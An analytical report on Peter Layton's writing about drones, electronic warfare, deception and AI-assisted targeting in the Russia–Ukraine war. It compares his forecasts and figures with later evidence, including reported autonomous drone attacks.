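# Peter Layton on drones, autonomy and AI in the Russia–Ukraine war

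## Who Peter Layton is and what he has written about the war

Peter Layton is an Australian defence analyst and retired Royal Australian Air Force officer who writes about air power, military robots and artificial intelligence. Much of his recent work draws on the war in Ukraine. In 2023 he called it the first major robot war. Since 2025 he has used it as a leading example to argue for what he calls heterogeneous air power, meaning air forces that combine crewed aircraft with rockets, missiles and drones.

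He left the air force as a group captain, a rank equal to colonel. AIIA Queensland's profile *Peter Layton (Dr)* lists fast jets, maritime patrol, major equipment projects and a posting as defence attaché, but his speciality was force structure, which means deciding which units and equipment an armed force should have, and how many of each. He did some of that work at the Pentagon, and the US Secretary of Defense gave him a medal for it. He holds a doctorate in grand strategy from the University of New South Wales, taught the subject at the US National Defense University and wrote a book on it. The Lowy Institute's author page, *Peter Layton*, also lists a 2006 essay prize from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), the London defence think tank where he is now an associate fellow. He is also a visiting fellow at the Griffith Asia Institute in Queensland and writes for The Interpreter,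 the Lowy Institute's online magazine.

Layton's questions about Ukraine reflect his training as a planner. He writes more about how many drones a factory can make in a month, and whether an air force could replace its jets before a war ended, than about how a platoon survives under drones.

### The war's drones in brief

The most common drone at the front is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which is small and cheap. Its operator sees through its camera, usually by wearing goggles, and typically crashes it into a target at short range. Layton's *A visual guide to 14 of the drones wreaking havoc in Ukraine* describes Russia's main model, the Molniya-2, as a plywood aircraft that costs less than a thousand dollars to assemble and carries a repurposed mortar or artillery shell. FPV pilots also chase helicopters and other drones, drop mines, and land their drones beside roads to wait for vehicles.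 Slower multicopters, many of them ordinary Chinese camera drones, handle surveillance, radio relay and some of the bombing. Winged reconnaissance drones such as the Russian Orlan-10 fly further, return to base, and find targets for artillery and FPV crews.

A one-way attack drone flies a long distance and destroys itself when it hits its target, usually a city, power station, refinery or air base. The best known is the Iranian-designed Shahed 136, which Russia builds as the Geran-2.

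Most of these machines depend on radio or satellite signals, so both armies use electronic warfare to jam, deceive or locate the other side's radio links, radars and satellite navigation. Oleksandra Molloy, who studies the war for the Australian Army Research Centre, traces this contest in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*. In 2023 FPV crews worked mainly on two radio bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they had spread out between roughly 300 and 1,200 megahertz, and the jammers at the front were too few and too limited in range to cover that spread. Engineers also found two ways to avoid jamming. One is to steer the drone through a hair-thin fibre-optic cable, which Layton says can be up to 40 kilometres long. The other is to let the drone guide itself through the last part of its flight.

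That second method is a small example of autonomy, a machine's ability to carry out a task without human control. A drone that holds its course for a few seconds after losing its signal has some autonomy, and one that searched for, chose and attacked a target alone would have far more.

Attrition is the wearing down of a force by losses it must replace to keep fighting. Layton (2026) writes in *The New Heterogenous Air Force Model* that both air forces lost crewed aircraft at an unacceptable rate in the opening phase of the war, and then conserved the aircraft they had left. Small consumer drones appeared in very large numbers from the middle of 2022. According to RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'*, FPV and one-way attack drones became steadily more important to Ukraine's defence from 2023, while Russia expanded its own production many times over.

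Ukraine's production and use of drones have grown enormously since then. Molloy reports that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, and that more than 500 companies made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. Ukraine's forces used around 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and over 200,000 a month in 2025. Ukraine also created a separate branch of its armed forces, the Unmanned Systems Forces, to fly them. A summary of a talk by the retired US general David Petraeus, in RUSI's *The Future of War*, puts Ukrainian output at about eight million drones of all kinds a year.

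The long-range campaigns also grew. Russia's largest raid up to late May 2025 included 298 attack and decoy drones, and in early September it sent some 810 in one night. It launched more drones in March 2026 than in any earlier month of the war, as Ryan notes in *Frontlines and strategic fault lines*. By then Ukraine was hitting back on a larger scale than before. Its drones and cruise missiles struck Moscow on 17 May 2026 in what the Kyiv Independent called one of Ukraine's largest raids of the war. By July, according to Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026), strikes on refineries and transport a hundred kilometres or more behind the front had led Russia's Defence Ministry to begin overhauling the country's air defences, which the minister promised to finish by November. Ukraine had also begun to use intermediate-range drones against supply traffic between the front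 line and the distant refineries. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, doubts that Russia could afford to fit every lorry with its own defences.

Molloy estimates that drones cause about 80 per cent of battlefield casualties and 60 to 70 per cent of the damage and destruction of Russian equipment. The RUSI summary of Petraeus gives an estimate of nearly 90 per cent of Russia's killed and wounded on the front line. Petraeus's figure covers only Russian losses and includes all unmanned systems. Molloy's covers tactical drones in the air and does not specify whose casualties, although the figures beside it concern Russian equipment and Ukrainian targeting. A fair reading for 2026 is that drones cause around four-fifths or more of Russian front-line casualties. Molloy cautions, however, that Ukraine relied on FPV drones partly because it was at times short of artillery shells,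 so the share reflects the weapons Ukraine had available as well as what drones can do.

### The texts, in order

Years before the invasion, Layton predicted in *Our New Model Robot Armies* (2018) that cheap robots would make equipment central to armies and favour the defender in land warfare.

*Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* (2021), a paper for the Australian Defence College, is about how commanders might combine people and AI in battle at sea, on land and in the air. It deals with "narrow" AI, which is good at particular tasks, such as picking an object out of a cluttered background, and useless outside them. Layton acknowledged at the time that AI was unproven in real combat, so the paper offers ideas to compare with the war rather than evidence about it.

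Layton turned to the war in a short article for The Interpreter in early September 2023, asking what two events of the previous week meant for future wars. Australian-made cardboard drones had attacked a Russian air base, and the Pentagon had announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. A second article from the same days, *US military plans to unleash thousands of autonomous war robots*, discusses the American programme. The Interpreter article has little more than a paragraph on Ukraine, and the rest concerns Washington, China and Australia.

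He dealt with Ukraine's own choices most directly in a Kyiv Independent op-ed, *Ukraine needs to rethink its long-range strike strategy*, which he wrote as the country's Hrim-2 ballistic missile was entering service. He asked what Ukraine should aim its new long-range weapons at. It could keep hitting fuel, munitions and air bases to deny Russia victory, or it could put pressure on Russia's leaders, as NATO had done to Serbia's in the 1999 Kosovo war. He judged Ukraine's strikes at that point too infrequent to deny Russia victory. The raids of 2026 have made that description out of date, but they do not show which strategy was better.

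In 2025 his subject changed from robots to the make-up of air forces. A January article in 19FortyFive, an American defence site, considered how the US Air Force could become nimble enough to cope with surprise. *Non-Western Airpower*, in The RUSI Journal, examined how states and armed groups outside the West use air power to coerce their opponents. *Heterogeneous air power is here* (2025), published in June in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's magazine, discussed what should replace an air force built solely around crewed aircraft. *Building an Air Force for a Long, Big War* (2025) considered how Australia might create such a force. The visual guide, which he wrote for The Conversation in the second half of the year, is the plainest of these pieces and explains what the various drones are and which of them Australia has.

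Layton published the fullest version of the argument in the US Air Force's Air & Space Power Journal on 5 February 2026. He asks whether an air force could survive a long war between great powers if it could not replace the aircraft it lost, but he does not cover how to build the alternative or how to fight with it. The subject is contested. The contents page of Air University's *Air & Space Power Journal Volume 36 Issue 1, Spring 2026* (2026) lists an article in the same issue on the enduring primacy of air superiority, which compares Ukraine's stalemate unfavourably with Israel's victory over Iran in 2025.

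On 17 March 2026 he made the case at the Australian air force's Air and Space Power Conference in Canberra. His talk, *Heterogenous Air Power at War*, is about what six air wars, all under way within six weeks of mid-2025, have in common. They are the war in Ukraine, the American and Israeli campaigns against the Houthis in Yemen, the four-day clash between India and Pakistan, the civil war in Myanmar, and Israel's twelve-day war with Iran. Layton gave the talk two months before the big Moscow raid, and in his account of long-range attack the mass is mostly Russia's.

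### What he works from

Layton draws on a wide range of sources and makes frequent use of figures. His 2026 journal article cites news agencies, Ukrainian news sites, think tanks such as RUSI and the International Institute for Strategic Studies, US government auditors, and histories of aircraft production in the Second World War. He relies heavily on the history, taking wartime loss rates and factory-building times from the 1940s and asking what they would mean for a modern air force. He has also written a separate paper on mobilisation, which APO's *Peter Layton* page lists as *National mobilisation during war*. Neither the journal article nor the Canberra talk reports interviews or fieldwork in Ukraine.

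This way of working suits his question, since he can establish that Russia builds about two combat aircraft a month without visiting the front. But it leaves him dependent on other people's counts, and his figures for drones are not always consistent.

Layton's journal article puts Russian FPV drone output at more than 300,000 a month in late 2024, while his talk puts it at more than 170,000 a month in mid-2025. The source of the higher figure is a more likely explanation for the difference than a near-halving of production. The article's footnote cites a Bulgarian website's report with 300,000 in its headline, but that report dates from January 2024, many months before the period Layton applies the number to. The lower figure agrees with the two million a year that he cites in the visual guide as Russia's plan. The article also says, citing a Ukrainian news site, that Russia sent just over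 7,500 FPV drones to the front in the first two weeks of February 2025. That is about a twentieth of two weeks' output at the article's monthly rate. Layton does not comment on the gap, but the site may have counted only some of the drones, or the production figure may be inflated.

His figures for Geran drones also vary. The visual guide puts Russian production in mid-2025 at 2,700 a month, while the Canberra talk puts it at 7,100 "Shahed-like" drones a month. Decoys may account for some of the difference. His journal article allows a rough check. It puts total launches at almost 29,000 by the middle of 2025 and about 54,500 by the end of the year, which is about 4,250 a month in the second half.

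Layton's argument against crewed aircraft still holds, because it rests on the ratio of drones to combat aircraft that Russia makes. Whether Russia makes 2,700 one-way attack drones a month or 7,100, that ratio is over a thousand to one. However, his figures cannot be used to establish a trend or to compare one year closely with the next.

Molloy, by contrast, interviewed 38 people for her 2026 study, including Ukrainian front-line soldiers and drone makers. Her detail about radio bands and the interception of video feeds comes from those interviews. Her study has limits too, since all the participants were anonymous and all were Ukrainian or Australian, with no Russians among them. Layton cites her earlier study, from 2024, for his statement that drones in Ukraine go from prototype to the front in a three-month cycle. He repeated the figure in Canberra in March 2026, but by the middle of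 that year Molloy was describing cycles of weeks.

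## The transparent battlefield: finding, hiding and deceiving

A transparent battlefield has so many sensors that forces can rarely move or gather unseen. The Economist applied the phrase to Ukraine in *The added dangers of fighting in Ukraine when everything is visible* (2025), which describes layers of surveillance. Satellites scan the ground, tactical drones range 200 kilometres or more, and smaller drones pass their sightings to FPV crews. Thermal cameras pick out soldiers at night. Tollast's RUSI article, *Drones and the War for the Transparent Battlefield*, treats transparency as something each side tries to gain for itself and deny to the other. This sense is more useful because an army that loses its drones to jamming loses its view of the battlefield while its enemy can still see.

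Layton wrote "The battlefield will become transparent" in his 2021 paper, but he was forecasting AI-enabled war in general. The idea appears in his Canberra talk, his visual guide and his Strategist article, but he does not use the phrase there to describe Ukraine; others applied it to this war.

The phrase "transparent battlefield" also conflates being detected, identified and hit. Detection means that a sensor registers something, and identification means that a person or program works out what it is. To hit a target, a weapon must reach it before it moves and get past whatever protects it.

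Any of these can fail while the others succeed. The Strategist article recounts that in June 2025 Ukraine used commercial trucks to bring small drones close to distant Russian air bases. The trucks were in plain view on public roads, but Russia did not recognise them as launchers. The 117 drones destroyed or seriously damaged some 20 strategic bombers and other aircraft, by Layton's count. Ballistic missiles, by contrast, are hard to mistake for anything else once in flight, yet Ukraine shot down only 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles from September to November 2026, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026).

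### "Find and fool"

In 2021 Layton summed up AI's use in war as "find and fool". Finding came first because he expected narrow AI to do it better and much faster than people. He imagined a defender scattering cheap sensors across the ground well before a war. Some would detect sound, vibrations or radio emissions, and others would take pictures. Each would process part of its data on the spot and send the rest to a fusion centre, where software would combine the reports and predict the enemy's next moves. It would then give a commander a ranked list of targets, with a suitable weapon for each. Once the commander approved, the software would pass the coordinates to the guns, missiles or attack drones. Layton called this cycle "sense–predict–agree–act", and expected it to turn defended territory into a "no-go zone".

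Layton already had an example from Ukraine of the effects of finding targets quickly. On 11 July 2014 a Ukrainian brigade was moving near Zelenopillya, about ten kilometres from the Russian border, when its soldiers noticed small drones overhead. Russian rockets followed shortly afterwards, and within five minutes they had destroyed the equipment of two understrength battalions and killed some 30 soldiers. At that time, Russian forces in Ukraine took 12 to 15 minutes to destroy a target after finding it. By the time Layton wrote, they reportedly took three or four minutes on exercises.

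Layton called his answer to this danger "fool". He argued that deceiving an algorithm takes far less effort than building one, and that decoys can mislead even simple automation. He cited the Phalanx, a rapid-firing naval gun that can pick its own targets under human supervision. The only time it was used in combat in that mode, it fired at a cloud of decoy chaff instead of the incoming missile.

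Layton therefore wanted forces to manage everything that could reveal them, including heat, noise, radio emissions and visible shape. He borrowed the US Marine Corps' term for this, a "battle of signatures". Small robots might drive around imitating a missile battery's transmissions, or drones might imitate patrolling fighters. Aircraft could move constantly between a main base and several temporary airfields, so that the enemy fired its missiles at empty runways. The deception would have to fool several kinds of sensor at once, and might have to last until the war ended.

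### Listening for Shaheds

Ukraine's acoustic network is the closest match to this forecast. In 2021 Layton had suggested that several hundred cheap, individually poor sensors might together track aircraft, and he listed sound among the things they could detect. In July 2024 he described a working system of this kind in The Conversation. News Minimalist's *Drones drive innovation in Ukraine's evolving warfare landscape* (2024) summarises the article. Ukraine had put about 9,500 mobile phones on poles to listen for the engines of incoming Shaheds. A central system combined their reports to follow a drone from one group of phones to the next, and the defences destroyed about 80 per cent of the Shaheds.

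The phones only detect threats. Fighters, missile crews, mobile gun teams, interceptor drones and jammers have to stop them, so the 80 per cent figure measures the whole defence. Here a transparent sky also helps the defender, whereas most writing about transparency concerns the danger to troops trying to move.

Layton's later figures appear to agree with the 80 per cent. In his Canberra talk, he said that Russia launched about 4,000 drones at Ukrainian cities between 5 May and 16 June 2025, and that "probably 700", or 17.5 per cent, hit. But the other 82.5 per cent were not necessarily shot down. Some may have lost their way under jamming, crashed, or never carried a warhead.

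Decoys are the largest complication. Layton's visual guide describes simplified Gerans that carry no warhead and are meant to distract air defences. If a third of the 4,000 drones were decoys and all 700 hits came from armed ones, then about 2,670 armed drones flew and 26 per cent of them got through. If half were decoys, the figure would be 35 per cent. A defence can therefore stop four-fifths of all drones, using some of its ammunition on decoys, and still let through a quarter or a third of the armed ones.

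Ukraine's official figures make it hard to remove decoys from the count. For October 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 2,688 jet-powered Shaheds and gives a combined figure of 4,455 for propeller-driven Shaheds, lighter Gerbera drones and Parodiya decoys. The headline of the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) gives a much lower total for the same month. If that total leaves out Gerberas and Parodiyas, they made up about a third of what Ukraine brought down, but the two counts may differ for some other reason.

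The latest weekly figures, for 22 to 28 November 2026, are close to Layton's. Russia launched more than 1,900 drones and Ukraine shot down or jammed almost 1,600 of them, or 83 per cent, according to the news digest h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). The rate was 77 per cent for jet Shaheds and 91 per cent for the other drones, according to Vivdych's *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (2026). Jet Shaheds were nearly 60 per cent of the launches but almost four-fifths of the drones that got past, 255 against roughly 70. Speed is the most likely reason, since a faster drone leaves gun crews and interceptors less time after the warning. Ukraine has done better against the jets on single days, and its air force reported a record 84 per cent on 30 September, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian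 air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026).

Russia can also do more damage even if the percentage of its drones that get through stays steady. Layton's 700 hits in six weeks come to about 16 a day. In the November 2026 week, about 46 drones a day got past the defences, at almost the same overall rate. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because not all of the 46 will have hit something.

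These are also the defender's own wartime counts. Russia similarly claimed to have intercepted more than 2,300 Ukrainian drones in the last week of May 2025. Layton sensibly writes "probably", and the same caution applies to all such figures.

### Cover, decoys and cages at the front

Cities cannot hide, so they depend on shooting and jamming for defence. Layton's 2024 article described soldiers and vehicles at the front as mostly trying to avoid being found. They use cover, jamming, wooden decoys and wire cages, each of which interrupts the attack at a different point. Trees and buildings prevent detection. A wooden gun works if the enemy mistakes it for a real one and wastes a drone or a shell on it. A cage helps a vehicle that the enemy has already identified, because the drone may explode against the wire before it reaches the armour. Jamming can cut the pilot's video or controls on the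 final approach.

Jamming doesn't work against fibre-optic drones, so defenders have to rely more on cover, decoys and physical barriers. Drone pilots also need to hide. They are well trained, scarce and close to the front, and Layton notes that both sides now hunt them.

The deception methods Layton reported from Ukraine in 2024 were cruder than those he had forecast. He had expected mobile machines to feed false signals to an enemy's AI for months. The methods used in Ukraine relied largely on carpentry, wire and radio noise, and were usually meant to mislead a person watching video. That difference may narrow as target-recognition software spreads, although a decoy that fools a person will not always fool a program, or vice versa. His broader expectation, that deception would become more valuable as targets became easier to find, has held up well. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan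 and Singer, 2025) is a full report on Ukraine's lessons about deception.

### The drone wall

In Canberra, Layton described a "drone wall" or "drone line" that Ukraine was starting to build in mid-2025. He defined it as a "weapons engagement zone", an area where the defender can find and attack whatever enters. It was to grow to some 1,500 kilometres long, 30 to 50 kilometres deep and several thousand feet high. It would contain attack drones, interceptors, mine-laying drones, airborne sensors and electronic warfare, and robots would bring supplies. He said Taiwan and Japan planned coastal versions for 2027 and 2028.

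Other accounts agree about the depth and effect. The University of Glasgow's *Is Ukraine the future of war?* describes a front line blurred into a "kill zone" 40 kilometres deep. Kirichenko (2025), in *From drone wall to robot shield*, calls the drone wall a layered defence and credits it with blunting Russian assaults, including motorcycle charges.

The zone resembles the contested middle area in Layton's 2021 paper, which divided a land battlefield into three parts. Friendly firepower dominates the near area and enemy firepower dominates the far area. In the middle, both sides can strike and everyone "must fight dispersed to survive". Layton listed attack drones as one of several weapons, along with long-range guns and missiles. In Ukraine, drones have become the main weapon of the middle area and have made it very wide.

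Layton draws the same conclusion for air forces as for armies. In The Strategist in June 2025, he argued that they must split into small elements, each a less attractive target, and "deceive and confuse" the enemy. Rockets, missiles and drones suit this better than crewed aircraft because they do not need runways or large support facilities. Similar advice appears in a land operating concept quoted by 19FortyFive, under which troops "disperse, deceive, and conceal themselves" while they hunt the enemy's guns, sensors, supplies and headquarters.

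Two of the other wars in the Canberra talk provide a fair test of that advice, with different results. The Houthis survived an American campaign that struck some 1,000 targets. Layton attributes the survival of their attack units to tiny size, dispersal, constant movement, camouflage and strict control of radio emissions. Iran's missile crews did far worse. Israel first suppressed the air defences over western Iran, then kept drones overhead to search for launchers, and put some 400 of about 500 out of action in 12 days. Hiding is evidently much harder when the enemy can search from overhead for as long as he likes. In Ukraine both sides can do that near the front, but neither can do it freely deep in the other's territory.

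Dispersal has drawbacks too. Layton pointed out in 2021 that small, robot-heavy units still depend on large depots and repair centres, which are hard to hide and which the enemy will try hardest to hit. Scattered troops also find it harder to mass for an attack.

### Surprise and movement

Even perfect detection would not reveal what troops intend to do. On 6 August 2024 Ukraine surprised Russia by sending several brigades into its Kursk region. The troops had assembled in neighbouring Sumy, where a build-up could just as easily have been a precaution against a Russian attack. Within a week Ukraine's commander reported control of about 1,000 square kilometres.

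The Kursk incursion counts against the most confident part of Layton's 2021 scheme, in which software predicts the enemy's moves. He recognised that the software must first find the enemy, but that is not enough if the same deployment fits two different plans. The incursion supports the other half of the paper, where he wrote that keeping an adversary uncertain would be "critical" for small units advancing through hostile ground.

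The Kursk offensive proves that an army can still achieve surprise, but not that it can break through a dense belt of drones and hold what it gains. Ukraine chose a thinly guarded stretch of border and attacked a year before the drone wall that Layton describes. By the spring of 2025, Russia had retaken almost all the ground.

Shekhovtsov, in *Russia's War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing*, reports that both armies on the main front now attack largely in small mobile groups, and judges strategic breakthroughs "almost impossible". The "almost" matters because the difficulty comes from particular machines and radio links that an opponent can attack. Layton's survey describes how Myanmar's military did this. In mid-2025 it was advancing for the first time in four years, having learned to use new drones and powered paragliders and, crucially in his view, having bought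 Chinese equipment that jammed the rebels' drones. But the rebels flew mainly commercial hobby models, and the same jammers would achieve less in Ukraine, where many drones are now controlled through a cable.

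## Autonomy, AI-assisted targeting and the claim of a robot war

In September 2023, Layton called Ukraine "the first major robot war", referring to the scale of drone use. The two armies were using thousands of drones almost daily for surveillance, supply and attack, and had special units to fly them. He thought people had grown so used to this that they no longer noticed how new it was.

Layton said that the cardboard-drone raid on a Russian air base, one of the two events that prompted the article, may have destroyed several fast jets. He called the drones a swarm in the everyday sense of a group. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) defines a swarm more narrowly, as drones that coordinate with one another without a person directing them. Ukraine was still trying that on a small scale more than a year after the raid, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision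 and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with drone makers and Ukrainian officials.

The other event was the Pentagon's announcement of Replicator. Layton called it "a modern Dreadnought moment".

### The Dreadnought comparison

Layton expected cheap robots to have the same effect on armed forces as HMS Dreadnought had on navies. "Traditional militaries built around people are suddenly going bankrupt," he wrote. Dreadnought, which the Royal Navy launched in 1906, carried ten heavy guns where most earlier battleships had four, and its steam turbines made it faster. Britain's long lead in older battleships lost much of its value because rivals could start again from nearly the same point. Layton wrote that the ship made all existing warships obsolete, which is too strong, since cruisers, destroyers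 and submarines kept their uses.

Layton expected a force in which a few crewed ships, aircraft and tanks would work with many attritable robots, meaning machines built for reuse but cheap enough to risk. Many of the robots would protect the crews. American officials were more cautious, and stressed that Replicator would supplement expensive weapons rather than replace them. The comparison with Dreadnought is also awkward because that ship concentrated firepower in one expensive hull, while Replicator was supposed to spread it over thousands of cheap machines.

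### What Replicator delivered

Kathleen Hicks, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, promised in August 2023 to field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The budget was about $1 billion over two years. The systems the Pentagon has named include the Switchblade 600, which circles before it strikes, several small reconnaissance drones and, reportedly, an underwater vehicle.

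T.S. Allen, who ran the programme's first phase and left a couple of months before the August deadline, said it had delivered hundreds of drones by early summer 2025 and had thousands more on contract. Aviation Today (2025) quotes him as calling the result "sort of, mission accomplished". DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025) pointed out that hundreds fell short of the goal, and the Pentagon would not give DefenseScoop a newer number. Hicks and Sherman, her former speechwriter, defend the programme in their history of it, *Move Fast and Scale* (2026), but cannot say whether it met its target on time. They think it may have done so later. They also describe how Congress hindered the programme by passing the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passing a regular one for 2025.

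The Pentagon told The Washington Times (2025) that the programme's whole portfolio had since moved to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command. In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he aims to establish by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The money has grown far more than the organisation. The Pentagon's 2027 request includes $53.6 billion for drones, defences against them and related costs, and Hegseth wants roughly $50 billion more for autonomous and robotic systems. He expects hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year and millions later (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*).

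Layton was therefore right about the direction of American policy but overestimated its speed. Days after the announcement, he wrote that Replicator "is quickly building" thousands of systems, when it had built none. The Royal Navy built Dreadnought in little more than a year, whereas three years after Layton's article the United States is still setting up the command meant to use its robots.

The comparison works better for Ukraine and Russia. By 2025 Ukraine was using many times as many drones each month as Replicator's two-year goal, although most were cheaper and had a shorter range than a Switchblade 600. But even there, armies built around people have not become obsolete. Ukraine wants machines at the front largely because it has too few soldiers, a sign of how much soldiers still matter. Molloy (2026) describes the change as "evolution, not revolution". Alvaro (2026), in an article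 with that title, reports Molloy's finding that human judgement and technical skill remain central to success.

### Who chooses the target

Layton's 2023 article defined an autonomous robot as one that can carry out complex military missions without human intervention. Few of the war's drones meet that definition, as he acknowledged in his July 2024 article for The Conversation. He also wrote that target-recognition software was unreliable and that jamming was the main reason to add autonomy. "Robot war" is a fair description if it refers to any machines without crews, but it is misleading if it implies that machines decide whom to attack.

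Most of Layton's examples involve remote control, as he said in Canberra of FPV drones. A fibre-optic cable makes such a drone harder to jam but not more autonomous. Removing the infantry does not make an attack more autonomous either. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no soldiers alongside them, but people steered the machines remotely.

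A drone with some autonomy can fly without a pilot to a destination a person has chosen, for instance by comparing the ground below with stored images when it has no satellite signal. The basic Shahed also flies to a destination set before launch, but it relies on satellite navigation. The cardboard drones probably belong in the same category as the Shahed, but Layton did not explain how they were guided.

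With AI-assisted targeting, software picks out a vehicle or a soldier in the video, the operator approves the attack, and the drone can complete its approach even if it loses the signal. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has switched it on. Among Layton's examples, only the Phalanx naval gun in its automatic mode clearly meets this definition. Replicator's machines are officially described as "autonomous", but the Pentagon has released too little information to determine whether they meet it.

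### What the software can do

Layton's description of 2024 was accurate. That year Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a per cent of the nearly two million drones it built. CSIS found that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield and that people still made the decisions to attack.

But limited autonomy was already useful. CSIS reports that drones that steered themselves to the target succeeded 70 to 80 per cent of the time, against 10 to 20 per cent for manually flown drones. At those rates, an army needs five to ten manually flown drones for each success, but only one or two self-steering ones. The range of recognition software had grown from 300 metres to about one kilometre in combat and two in good conditions. Soldiers could learn to use the autonomous functions in a day or less. These figures come largely from people who make or use the equipment,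 and "success" could mean landing within a reasonable radius of the target.

Recognition software has since spread faster than evidence that it is reliable. According to The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026), Ukraine has more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems at the front, and one company sells a basic guidance module for $150. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Defence Ministry's AI centre, says that software scanning drone video detects roughly 70 per cent of enemy equipment, in about 2.2 seconds. He gives no rate for false alarms, which would matter more if the software could attack by itself. The head of the company selling the $150 module wants standard tests because buyers have no common way to compare such products.

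Jamming is still a strong reason for adding autonomy. Associated Press' *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies* describes newer systems that keep tracking a target despite electronic attack. But armies can also get round jamming while leaving the pilot in control, by using fibre-optic cables or mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay the signal to one another. Russia turned to mesh networks after losing access to Starlink's satellite internet in 2026. Neither method is easy to use at long range. Ukraine's mid-range drones hit supply traffic more than 100 kilometres behind the front, well beyond the 40 kilometres that Layton gives for the longest cables, and they lock on to their targets for the final approach. Jamming probably encourages autonomy most at these distances.

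In RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare*, published on 26 November 2026, the analyst Noah Sylvia concludes that connecting data and systems has contributed more to Ukraine's successes than AI and automation. Delta, the country's battlefield-management system, combines reports from a vast number of users and sensors. AI can use such data only after someone has connected the feeds, and Ukraine's decentralised forces often struggle to supply them reliably. Sylvia found that AI mostly performed narrow tasks, such as tracking an object in a video or helping a drone navigate. The Sky Sentinel gun turret can in theory engage drones by itself, but its users rarely, if ever, use its autonomous mode. They described that mode as immature and largely ineffective because it lacked good training data, and aimed the guns by remote control.

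Sylvia relies on his own observations and conversations, so he cannot establish how much each factor contributed. His account is compatible with the high success rates for guided drones, because guidance helps in the last kilometre or so, after the rest of the system has found a target worth attacking. It also partly supports Layton's 2021 paper, in which a fusion centre had to combine the sensor reports before AI could help a commander.

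### Reported attacks without human approval

The earliest reported case in Ukraine is a trial that the drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy described to New Scientist in June 2026. According to Сизов (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, the drones lost contact with their operators on entering a set area near Bakhmut, then searched for targets and attacked without them. Ukrainians later found wrecked equipment and dead Russian soldiers there. The evidence is one developer's account, and the drones' role in the deaths is inferred from what was found afterwards. The date is also uncertain, because he placed the trial about two years earlier but during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, which fits 2023 better than 2024. Шподарева (2026), in *Без оператора і без зв'язку*, wrote more carefully that the drones "may" have killed people. Ukraine did not adopt the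 technology widely.

The claim that Ukraine's Hornet drones attack autonomously is weaker. The Straits Times' opinion article *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026) says that they reportedly struck supply routes around Mariupol in June "without human intervention". The Strategist says only that the Hornet locks on to a target for the final approach, and a person may well have approved that target.

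In the best-documented case, a small winged Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall on 6 July 2026, and the debris killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which draws on the New York Times, reports that Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage and say they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. They found an Nvidia computer module and readable, unencrypted object-recognition code, according to Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026). Nvidia does not sell the module in Russia, but resellers do, according to Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). Such code is good evidence of what the drone was looking for but weaker evidence that no operator approved the attack, and the investigators work for one side in the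 war.

Other Russian models may belong in the same group. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes the V2U and the newer Geran-4 as finding their own targets. Ukraine intercepted a V2U in October 2025. The Ukrainian drone specialist Serhii Beskrestnov says that Russia is extensively using Geran and Molniya variants with onboard target recognition. Layton's 2025 guide described the Molniya as a simple plywood drone, so some of his examples have become more autonomous since he wrote about them.

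By contrast, Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* cites more than a dozen interviews to support the view in its title. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. If a soldier sends a drone into an area and tells it to look for lorries, some people would say that the soldier chose the target and others that the drone did. The fairest reading as of late 2026 is that attacks without human approval have probably happened, but there is no good evidence that either army routinely relies on them.

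### The comparison with artillery and mines

In a 2023 article, Layton defends military robots by comparing them with older weapons. He starts from the premise that robots are "indirect fire weapons", which usually kill out of the sight or control of whoever activates them, as artillery and landmines have done since the First World War. In Canberra he cited the British general Jonathan Bailey's observation that soldiers mostly fought enemies they could see until about 1916.

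The premise does not fit the FPV drone, whose pilot often watches the target until impact. It better fits a weapon that selects its own target, but such a weapon is not comparable to artillery. A gunner decides where a shell should land, though it may miss, whereas the user of an autonomous drone decides only where it should search and what for. A mine is a closer match because it explodes without anyone deciding to attack that particular person, and for that reason many states have banned anti-personnel mines. An autonomous drone is better than a mine because it is designed to tell a tank from a tractor and does not lie in a field for decades, but this hardly settles whether it is acceptable.

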